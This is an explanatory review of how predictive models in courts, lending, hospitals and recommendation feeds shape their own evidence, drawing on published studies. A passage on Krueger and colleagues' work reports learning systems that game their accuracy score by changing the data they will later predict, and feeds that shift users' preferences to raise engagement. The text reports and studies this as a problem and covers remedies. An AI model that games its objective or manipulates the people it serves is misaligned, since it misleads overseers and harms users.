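An auditor can also report every value that is consistent with the data and a stated assumption. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, developed a general way of doing this. For people with recorded features x, they write the true risk as

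μ*(x) = μ₁(x) + π₀(x)δ(x),

where μ₁(x) is the observed risk among those accepted and π₀(x) is the share rejected. The last term, δ(x), is the difference in risk between the rejected and the accepted. It's the only part the records don't contain, so the auditor has to choose limits for it.

For the 1,000 defendants with identical files, μ₁ is 10% and π₀ is 0.4. The range then depends on what the auditor is willing to assume about the 400 detained defendants:

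| Assumed risk of the detained, compared with the released | Misconduct rate if the court released all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The same | 10% |
| One to two times as high | 10% to 14% |
| One to four times as high | 10% to 22% |
| Anything from no misconduct to certain misconduct | 6% to 46% |

The true rate in this example was 22%, so an auditor who assumed that detained defendants were at most twice as risky as released ones would have reported a range that excluded it. Without any assumption about detained defendants, the range would have included the true rate but been too wide to be of much use.

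Quasi-random assignment can narrow the range without any assumption about trend lines. Of Judge A's 1,000 defendants, 261 committed misconduct and 100 were detained, so how they would have behaved is unknown. The rate for all defendants must therefore be between 26.1% and 36.1%, apart from sampling error. Both extrapolated figures, 31% and 33%, fall within this range. Judges B and C detained more people, so their ranges are wider.

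A lender can sometimes use a proxy, an outcome available for both accepted and rejected applicants. Someone who was refused a mortgage may have a credit card, and a default on the card is some evidence that they would have defaulted on the mortgage. The lender must assume that the proxy is as informative about rejected applicants as about accepted ones.

### Credit scores tested on funded loans

Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. Applicants also affected which applications became loans, because some turned down the bank's offer. For example, an applicant may have had a better offer from another lender. Having such an offer is related to the risk of default, but the bank's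 data does not record it.

The researchers built a credit score from funded loans and asked how well it would work for all applicants. They assumed that unfunded applicants could be up to Γ times as likely to default as funded ones with the same recorded features. With Γ = 2, the mean squared error for all applicants could be anywhere from slightly lower to 27% higher than for funded loans.

They also measured how well the score ranked applicants, using the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. A score with no predictive value would get 0.5. The figure was 0.637 for funded loans, but with Γ = 1.5 it could be from 0.575 to 0.705 for all applicants. At the bottom of that range, the score's advantage over chance would be almost halved.

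A test on funded loans may also give the wrong answer about fairness. The score's mean squared error was 24.2% higher for applications below the median income than for those above it. As Γ increases, the range of possible errors for each income group widens, and the two ranges begin to overlap at Γ = 1.69. So the score must be less accurate for lower-income applicants as a whole, unless unfunded applicants could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. The bank's records don't show whether they were, so these results indicate how far a test on funded loans could be wrong but don't establish that it was.

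A different assumption would also change who gets credit. Rambachan and colleagues built a more cautious score, which estimated the highest risk each applicant could have if Γ were 2. If the bank had funded only the one-third of applicants with the lowest predicted risk, switching between the two scores would have changed the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

A lender often has several models with similar overall accuracy. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) point out in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* that these models can differ markedly in their predictions for individuals and in how fairly they treat groups. Their method finds the range of disparities among the equally good models and identifies the model with the smallest disparity. It accounts for selective labels but assumes that, among applicants with the same recorded features,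 selection was unrelated to the risk of default. That assumption could fail if some applicants had better offers elsewhere, and the lender might then choose a model that was fairest only for the people it had already funded.

### When the model chooses its own evidence

In the examples so far, people's decisions determined which outcomes were recorded. If a lender approves everyone whose score is above a fixed cut-off, the model's scores determine whose outcomes are recorded, and applicants may also change in response to the model. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study these two problems together in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. The theorem that retraining settles on a stable model assumes that the lender sees outcomes for everyone. Valdrighi and colleagues show that retraining only on accepted applicants can lead to a different model.

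Their proof uses a simple example in which nine-tenths of applicants are of one type, one-tenth are of another, and all of them would repay. The model has a single adjustable weight, which can't be negative. A higher weight raises the predicted chance of repayment for the smaller group and lowers it by the same amount for the larger group. The lender accepts anyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%, so with any weight above zero it accepts only the smaller group.

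Suppose the weight can be at most 3 and the lender starts with 1. Everyone it accepts repays, so the best fit to the new records is the highest weight allowed. The table shows the model's average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the chance it gave to repayment:

| Model | Predicted repayment, smaller group | Predicted repayment, larger group | Error on accepted applicants | Error on all applicants |
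|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial (weight 1) | 73% | 27% | 0.31 | 1.21 |
| Retrained on accepted applicants (weight 3) | 95% | 5% | 0.05 | 2.75 |
| Best fit to all applicants (weight 0) | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

After retraining, a reviewer who looked only at accepted applicants would see the error fall by more than four-fifths, but the error across all applicants more than doubles. The lender now gives nine-tenths of its applicants a 5% chance of repaying, although all of them would repay. Because it rejects them, it will never receive a record that contradicts this estimate. The model with zero weight accepts everyone, but it would look worst to this reviewer.

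Nobody in this example changes their behaviour in response to the model, so selective labels are enough to cause the failure. The example is artificial because it restricts the model to one non-negative weight. It shows how badly retraining can go wrong, but not that ordinary credit models fail this badly.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that also uses the features of rejected applicants. For each rejected applicant, the lender sets a lower and an upper limit on the chance of repayment, then trains the model against a pessimistic estimate of its error within those limits. Past approvals help narrow the limits. If an applicant resembles people who repaid 80% of the time, and the chance of repayment can't differ by more than ten percentage points between applicants that similar, the limits are 70% and 90%.

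The guarantee combines this uncertainty with the strength of the feedback. Let κ (kappa) be the largest difference that the missing outcomes can make to the model in one round of retraining, and let η (eta) stand for εβ/γ, the ratio that must be below 1 for ordinary retraining to converge. In the long run, the model stays within

κ / (1 − η)

of the stable model that the lender would have reached with everyone's outcomes. For the lender whose forecasts drove defaults from 4% towards 8%, η was one half, so the distance could be up to 2κ. Stronger feedback therefore makes the same gap in the records more damaging. The guarantee doesn't say that the model will stop changing, only that it will stay within this distance.

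They tested the method in a lending simulation based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The model's predictions raised the credit scores of people who were likely to repay and lowered those of people who were likely to default. The method ended closer to the stable model than any alternative did and performed nearly as well as a lender that saw every outcome. Adding data from earlier versions of the model was hardly better than training on the latest accepted applicants alone. A method that relied partly on inverse probability weighting failed badly, possibly because applicants below the cut-off had no chance of acceptance.

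In these main tests, the lender already knew how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants. A real lender with a fixed cut-off can't work this out from accepted applicants alone, because the people just below the cut-off might be very different from those just above it. In a further test, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated this rate from a small group of applicants the simulated lender had accepted at random.

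## Hospital risk models whose predictions change treatment

A hospital usually learns what happened to its patients whether or not a model flagged them, so it misses far fewer outcomes than a court or a lender does. But those outcomes depend on treatment, which doctors choose partly based on the model's predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can make a useful model look inaccurate and a harmful one look accurate.

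### Alerts that prevent the event they predict

One example of a self-defeating prediction concerns ward patients with sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which infection leads to organ failure. A model estimates the risk that a patient's blood pressure will drop dangerously (hypotension) within six hours, which may signal septic shock. When the risk is high, clinicians immediately give fluids and the steroid hydrocortisone, which may prevent the predicted drop.

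A model might correctly estimate that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of hypotension under ordinary care. If its alerts lead to early treatment that halves this risk, about 20 of them develop hypotension instead of 40. A reviewer who compares the predictions with these outcomes would conclude that the model overstates risk by a factor of two. This apparent error grows as the treatment becomes more effective, and it would disappear if staff ignored the alerts.

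Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If clinicians follow it closely and the model seems to overstate risk, treatment may have prevented the predicted outcomes, or the model may be bad. Adherence figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Comparing treated patients with flagged patients whom doctors chose not to treat can't either, because the doctors may have seen something at the bedside that is missing from the patient's record.

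### Poor prognoses that lead to less treatment

The same paper illustrates a self-fulfilling prediction with venovenous ECMO, a machine that oxygenates a patient's blood outside the body when the lungs fail. ECMO takes a lot of staff and equipment and often causes complications, so a hospital might refuse it to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. In the paper's hypothetical case, a model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Over the next five years the hospital denies ECMO to such patients and they die, so the retrained model predicts a 0% chance.

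A review would find little wrong with the model. It first predicted 9% survival and nobody survived, an error of 9 percentage points compared with the sepsis model's 20. After retraining, the error is zero. If better ECMO machines had meanwhile raised these patients' chances of survival to 30%, the hospital's data would not show it.

The rule also wrongly equates a high risk of death with a low chance of benefit. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that ECMO may be futile for someone with end-stage heart failure who can't have a heart transplant, but could help a transplant recipient whose risk of death is also high.

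### When harm improves the ranking

Developers often judge medical models by discrimination, meaning how well the models rank patients. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which was also used for the Australian credit score. It is the chance that a random patient with the predicted outcome got a higher score than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

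*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) shows that a model can harm patients while its AUROC rises. In the paper's example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best prognosis, who have slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy helps only the patients with fast-growing tumours, which respond better to it, so the centre stops treating the patients who would benefit.

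The paper gives no survival rates for this example, so let there be 100 patients of each kind. With radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-tumour patients and 40 of the fast-tumour patients survive six months. Without it, the slow-tumour figure is still 60 but the fast-tumour figure drops to 20. When a model gives only two different scores, its AUROC is

(sensitivity + specificity) / 2,

where sensitivity is here the share of survivors who got the higher score, and specificity is the share of those who died who got the lower one. Before deployment, 60 of the 100 survivors had slow tumours and 60 of the 100 who died had fast ones, so the AUROC is 0.60. Afterwards there are 80 survivors, 60 of them with slow tumours, and 120 deaths, 80 of them among patients with fast tumours. Sensitivity is now 75%, specificity is 67%, and the AUROC is 0.71. The same formula applied to the sepsis alert gives the opposite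 result:

| Model | Outcomes before | Outcomes after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer survival | 60 slow-tumour and 40 fast-tumour patients survive | 60 and 20 survive | 0.60 | 0.71 | 20 more deaths |
| Hypotension | 40 high-risk and 10 low-risk patients have it | 20 and 10 have it | 0.70 | 0.60 | 20 fewer cases |

If early treatment had cut the high-risk patients' rate to 10%, the AUROC would have fallen to 0.5, although the alerts would have prevented 30 cases.

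Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved their result for a deliberately simple setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth, and the mix of patients stays the same. Before deployment, doctors treat everyone or no one, and afterwards they treat only patients whose score is above a threshold. This means that treatment changes for just one of the two groups, so any change in the AUROC must come from that group. Whether the change is good news depends on the outcome the model predicts and on what doctors did before:

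| Patients treated under the model | Treated before the model | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those most likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those most likely to have a good outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those most likely to have a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those most likely to have a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |

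A model is called self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment. This always happens if treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome in either of the two groups the model distinguishes. When the predicted outcome is survival, any treatment that helps some patients and hurts none meets this condition, which includes much of ordinary medicine. If a hospital used to give such a treatment to everyone and now gives it only to patients with a better prognosis, the model's AUROC will stay the same or rise while the patients who are now excluded do worse. This is true regardless of how accurate the model was on historical records.

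In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects. The experiments used no patient data and assumed hospitals that treat everyone or no one, which few real hospitals do. The researchers recommend their version of the table only for judging in retrospect whether a hospital that skipped a proper evaluation may have done harm.

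### Calibration before and after deployment

A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% risk later have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated on historical records and still calibrated once doctors act on it, then it either changed nobody's treatment or changed only treatment that had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model isn't useful for treatment decisions.

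Both examples above fit the theorem. The cancer model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 20% survived. The sepsis model predicted that 40% of patients would develop hypotension, and 20% did. A calibration check would therefore have flagged the cancer model's harm, which the AUROC missed, but it would also have flagged the sepsis model's benefit. The reviewer has to determine whether the gap between prediction and outcome is good or bad for patients.

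The theorem holds because a calibrated model's average prediction equals the average outcome. If the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, and the same kinds of patients arrive in both periods, the average prediction doesn't change, so the average outcome can't have changed either.

"Not useful" is too strong because the theorem covers only the predicted outcome. If the cancer centre reversed its rule and treated the patients with the highest predicted risk of death, patients with slow tumours would no longer receive a treatment that did not help them. Survival would stay at 60% and 40% and the model would remain perfectly calibrated, but 100 people would avoid the side effects, as the policy intended.

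The proof, in van Amsterdam and colleagues' 2023 preprint, also requires that no two kinds of patient share a score, a condition most real models violate. If treatment helps half of the patients with a given score and hurts the other half equally, the model stays calibrated even though individual patients' outcomes change a great deal. Outside events can also offset the effect of treatment on calibration. If a more dangerous infection raised the high-risk sepsis patients' untreated risk to 80% and early treatment halved it, the model's prediction of 40% would be right, and the alerts would be preventing 40 cases in every 100 of these patients.

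### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an early outside test that found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations. The low AUROC is unlikely to be a sign of successful treatment, which Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest it could be in a test like this. The test left out hospitalizations in which staff could have received the alerts, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

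Kamran and colleagues asked whether the model could identify sepsis before clinicians suspected it. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. As signs of suspicion they took orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers took the highest score in each hospitalization up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier:

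| Predictions counted | AUROC | Flagged hospitalizations that involved sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before any of the four kinds of order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The AUROC was 0.53 when counting only predictions made before a blood culture order. Accounts of the study that give 0.47 use a different cut-off. Both values are close to chance.

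The model's inputs included antibiotics. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises, and if the patient later meets the criteria, that rise counts as a successful prediction even though it came from the doctor's suspicion. This explains only part of the drop in AUROC, because less information is also available early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

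These results apply to the first version of the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis were counted. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organizations still had the old one.

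The new figures may be somewhat too high, because alerts can affect who counts as having sepsis. The study's definition requires a culture, at least two doses of antibiotics, and signs of organ dysfunction. If an alert prompts a doctor to order the culture and the antibiotics, a patient with failing organs meets the definition partly because the model flagged them. Wong and colleagues raise this problem, but find it reassuring that the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change when the systems switched to the new version. However, all four systems had already been using the old version's alerts, so the steady rate shows only that switching models made little difference to it. The systems had also tuned the new version on their own past records, which the old alerts may have affected.

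Diagnosis codes can change even more after a system is deployed. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* reports on a hospital that introduced an AI-based sepsis programme. Among patients who had spent time on the participating wards, the share of stays with a sepsis code rose from 2.62% before the programme to 4.48% after it. A separate algorithm, which the researchers used as a proxy for actual sepsis, flagged 9.2% of these stays in both periods. Anyone who used the codes as labels would have concluded that sepsis had become about 70% more common.

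None of these accuracy figures measures whether patients did better. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* summarises a randomised test that did, in 598 emergency patients with sepsis. A warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. The warning came from the Epic model, according to Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. So a model that ranks patients poorly may still speed up care, although the pharmacist's message could account for much of the gain. Kamran and colleagues cite another study, in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

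The quasi-experimental study *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) reports much larger benefits. It compared 86,884 encounters in one health system before clinicians could see the Epic model's output with 14,254 in the four months afterwards. The researchers trained models on the earlier records to estimate what would have happened in the later period without it:

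| Outcome | Expected without the model | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 1.82% | 1.21% |
| Prolonged stay | 7.95% | 5.56% |
| Antibiotic use | 47.04% | 43.52% |

This design is meant to measure the counterfactual, but the estimated effect, a reduction of a third in all hospital deaths, is hard to believe. Kamran and colleagues note that sepsis contributes to roughly one in three hospital deaths in the United States, so the deployed model would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths. Something else probably changed too. The later period ran from late August to late December, which left out most of the winter, and a model trained on earlier records can't account for other improvements in care that began at about the same time.

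### Retraining on treated patients

Hospitals need to update their models as patients and medical practice change. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when developers fit a new score to recent records and replace the old one with it. One example is a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission.

Suppose 30% of patients on a drug need emergency admission, compared with 10% of similar patients who don't take it. The first risk score flags patients on the drug, doctors take them all off it, and their admission rate falls to 10%. Developers then fit the next score to records from the time of prediction, when these patients were still on the drug, and to their later outcomes. In these data the drug looks harmless. Once the new score replaces the old one, doctors no longer get a warning, patients stay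 on the drug, and the admission rate returns to 30%. The score after that flags the drug again, and the cycle repeats.

The first score estimates patients' risk from their characteristics. The second score estimates the risk for similar patients when doctors are acting on the first score, but the hospital has just switched the first score off. Liley and colleagues compare relying on the second score to concluding from a low rate of influenza in a vaccinated population that nobody needs the vaccine any more.

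Doctors may also respond by degrees and do more for a patient the higher the score. For the high-risk sepsis patients, let the actual risk of hypotension be 40% minus half of the predicted risk. Retraining then follows the same arithmetic as the self-defeating loan forecast:

| Round | Predicted risk | Hypotension that follows | Error the reviewer sees (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 20 |
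| 2 | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| 3 | 30% | 25% | 5 |
| 4 | 25% | 27.5% | 2.5 |
| Limit | 26.7% | 26.7% | 0 |

The reviewer sees the error halve every round, yet more patients develop hypotension than under the first score. The first score correctly predicted the risk without early treatment, which is what doctors needed to know. The final score correctly predicts the risk after doctors have responded to it, and because it is lower, they treat less. Acting on the first score requires more treatment, however, which a short-staffed hospital might not manage. Liley and colleagues therefore define the goal as preventing as many bad outcomes as possible on a fixed budget, and they give an example in which the score stabilizes without achieving that goal.

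Retraining doesn't always reach a performatively stable score like this one. Liley and colleagues proved that the predictions end up alternating between two values if, near the stable score, an extra percentage point of predicted risk leads to treatment that lowers the actual risk by a point or more. The only exception is when the predictions start exactly at the stable score. The proof assumes that each new score fits its data perfectly, so a better fit wouldn't stop the alternation. They also showed that a better method of fitting the model can produce worse measured performance once doctors are intervening, which might lead a hospital to reject the better model.

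*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid et al., 2023) simulated retraining a model after use, building a new model after another had been in use, and running two at once, with models that predicted death and acute kidney injury. The simulation used 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston, according to Belli's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023). ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023) reports that models could impair both their own performance and that of other models. A hospital could therefore train its first kidney model on records that a mortality model had already altered. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that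 health systems track which patients a model's predictions have affected. Developers could then at least tell which outcomes the predictions might have influenced.

Liley and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a randomly chosen holdout group for whom nobody calculates the score. They also suggest keeping the old score and adding the new one as a second step. Doctors would act on the old score, then use the new one to estimate the remaining risk, which is what it was fitted to predict. In a simplified version of their model, repeating this brings all patients towards the same level of risk, though the cost could be very high.

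Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that predict a patient's outcome under a specified treatment. For a high-risk sepsis patient, such a model would give a 40% risk with ordinary care and 20% with early treatment. For a patient with a fast-growing tumour, it would give a 40% chance of survival with radiotherapy and 20% without, so the cancer centre would have known in advance that withholding radiotherapy was a mistake. Building such a model requires data from large randomised trials, or ordinary records that contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the outcome.

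## Recommendation feeds rated by people the feed has changed

A recommendation feed is usually judged by whether people click on what it shows them, but the feed may have influenced what they want to click on. A patient's survival, by contrast, means the same thing whether or not a model predicted it.

A feed predicts which posts, videos or products a person will respond to and puts those at the top. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* that Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. The platform treats these responses as signs of interest and uses them to train and score the next model. Engagement is a popular measure because it is easy to collect, according to the researcher Ziv Epstein in a Stanford University article (2026),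 but it isn't the same as what people value.

If someone clicks on more political posts than before, the feed may have shown them more politics (changed exposure), they may have formed a habit of clicking on it (changed habits), or they may want more of it (changed preferences). Suppose a person sees 20 political posts and 80 sports posts a week and clicks on a tenth of each. Politics gets 2 of their 10 clicks. If the feed then shows 50 of each and the person still clicks on a tenth, politics gets 5 of the 10, and a model trained on clicks alone would estimate that their interest in politics had more than doubled.

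The platform can correct this mistake by dividing clicks by posts shown, which still gives a click rate of a tenth. But if the rate for political posts rises to a fifth, the log doesn't show why. The person may care more about politics, or may just tap whatever is at the top of the screen.

Clicks also give a poor estimate of how much activity a recommender causes. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Earlier estimates that recommenders generate 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue included all such clicks, so they were probably too high.

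### Retraining on recommended items

A feed can do harm through exposure alone. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 users whose preferences never change. In each round, ten new items arrive and every user picks one they haven't had before. To choose, each user multiplies how much they expect to like an item by a weight of n^(−0.8), where n is the item's place in the list. The tenth item has a weight of about 0.16, so a user picks it over the first only if they expect to like it more than six times as much.

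The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender, based on popularity, item attributes, friends' choices or patterns in who chose what. They also included a random recommender and an ideal one that had access to everyone's true preferences. In one version of the simulation, the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds without recommendations, and then ran for 50 more. In the other, they started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the next 90.

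Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If two people pick 50 items each and 20 are the same, they score 20/80, or 25%. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so the researchers used the pair's score under the ideal recommender as the benchmark.

When the recommenders trained only once, the overlap between users' choices rose slightly above the benchmark and then fell back to it. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one made users' choices more alike than the benchmark, and the excess kept growing without users liking what they chose correspondingly more. The users who lost most compared with the ideal recommender also tended to be those whose choices had become most like someone else's. The results for single and repeated training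 aren't entirely comparable, because the recommenders that trained once had 50 rounds of uninfluenced choices to learn from and the others had only ten.

The usual offline test of a recommender hides some of the recorded choices from a model and checks whether the model can predict them. Chaney and colleagues point out that this favours models similar to the one that was running when people made those choices. A better recommender could fail the test because it suggests things users never had a chance to see. In a preliminary experiment, reweighting the data made users better off and less alike.

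### Raising accuracy by changing the users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study what happens when users change. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own behaviour. A feed's accuracy can rise because the feed has become better at predicting its users or because its users have become easier to predict. Users can become easier to predict as a group if unpredictable people leave or if those who stay develop narrower interests.

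A recommendation model has an incentive to change its users whenever doing so would raise its score. The incentive is hidden if the training procedure gives the model no way to learn this, and a different procedure can reveal it. To test which procedures reveal it, Krueger and colleagues had a program predict two random numbers in every round, both zero on average. If the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round.

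Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for each, as the designers intend, gives an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds 0.25 to its error but removes the error on the first, for a total of 1.25. Models trained in the ordinary way almost never learned this strategy, because ordinary training adjusts each prediction only to reduce the current error.

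The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a model side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that predicts above 0.5 has an easier task in the next round, so it scores well and gets copied. Large populations often ended up using this strategy, although the error measure had not changed. The problem also appeared in a test without population-based training, where a standard reinforcement learning method called Q-learning settled on the unintended strategy in three of five runs, even though the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards.

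In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed, a user who sees a type of article at the top becomes more interested in that type. Users who like the top article come back more often, and the others come back less often. The researchers ran the feed 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without it. With it, accuracy rose faster, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated.

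Greater accuracy doesn't fully explain the extra drift, because among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those with population-based training changed their users more than equally accurate ones without it. A reviewer who tracked accuracy would have recommended the procedure that changed users most. The simulation assumes that recommendations change people, so it gives no evidence that real recommendations do. It does show that the choice of training procedure can affect how much users change.

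Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each model to a different copy of its environment in every round, so that it would not benefit from conditions it had created. This greatly reduced the unintended behaviour in the simple tests but did not work in the news feed.

### Penalising influence or giving no credit for it

One response is to estimate how a feed would change people's preferences and penalise the change during training. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tests this on simulated users who choose less randomly when they have certain tastes. A feed can therefore get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The penalised feed maximises the sum of three scores for each item, based on the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with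 a random feed.

| Value of the items users chose, judged by | Feed trained for immediate engagement | Feed trained for long-run engagement | Long-run feed with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Reviewers who judged the feeds by engagement would choose the middle one. But the items its users chose had no value by the preferences those users started with. The penalised feed did much better on the last two rows, but it was trained to, so these figures show only that the training worked. Although Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, it was about 30%, which a commercial platform would be unlikely to accept voluntarily.

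Real preferences can't be observed directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from what users had seen and chosen. Its estimates ranked the feeds correctly but overrated the worst one. For a long-run feed trained on the model's simulated users without the penalty, the model estimated a total of 7.17 across the three measures, when the true total was 3.36.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose giving a system no credit for results it achieves by changing its users. Their objective scores an action a by

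U(a, Z(ā)),

where U is the total reward, such as clicks, and Z(ā) is how the user's preferences would have developed under a default action ā. Suppose someone clicks on 40% of gardening posts and 30% of posts about a conspiracy theory, but a month of conspiracy posts would raise the second figure to 60%. A feed trained on long-run clicks has a reason to start showing them. If the default is that preferences stay as they are, the new objective still counts future conspiracy posts at 30%, so gardening wins. The feed could still respond if the person became interested in the theory for some other reason.

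Farquhar and colleagues removed the incentive to influence users from Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed. Users' interests then drifted more slowly, with little effect on accuracy. They still drifted, even when recommendations were random, because the simulated users always become more interested in what they see. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the remaining influence is harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove.

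Both proposals also require someone to choose the baseline preferences. If the baseline is a person's initial preferences, the penalty applies whether a listener has discovered jazz or been manipulated by the feed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would want a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed. They call the preferences that develop under a random feed "natural", but a random feed influences people too. Someone who has used a platform for years has no uninfluenced preferences on record. Farquhar and colleagues call choosing what to protect "a complicated ethical decision".

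This objection counts against any claim that these methods are neutral, but it isn't a reason to prefer ordinary engagement scores. Using those scores also involves a judgement about preference change, because it assumes that the change does no harm. A company could report its results under several baselines, and a feed that did badly under all of them would be hard to defend.

### YouTube recommendations compared with real viewing

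Experiments on real platforms have to choose a baseline too. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) compared what people watched with what YouTube would have recommended to them. They used the viewing histories of 125 people in an American panel, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed recommendations, with one taking the top video in the sidebar, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video.

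The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos. In the researchers' statistical model, the baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage, or about 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations (one standard deviation is 0.08). The gap grew with the number of far-right videos in the person's history. In a further experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to a centrist person's videos. The sidebar recommendations became neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos remained on the homepage after 90.

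This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 were not leading partisan viewers to more partisan videos than they would have chosen themselves. It can't rule out that recommendations changed viewers' preferences, because bots have no preferences. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the gap between people and bots to people's own preference for partisan videos, but earlier recommendations may have helped form that preference. The results also don't apply to the algorithm YouTube used before 2019, which researchers can no longer test.

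### Engagement compared with what users say they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten posts that the algorithm would have shown each of them. For the baseline, they collected the ten latest posts from accounts each user followed. Participants then rated the posts in random order.

| Outcome | Algorithm's selection compared with the latest posts (SD) |
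|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the post | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wants to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
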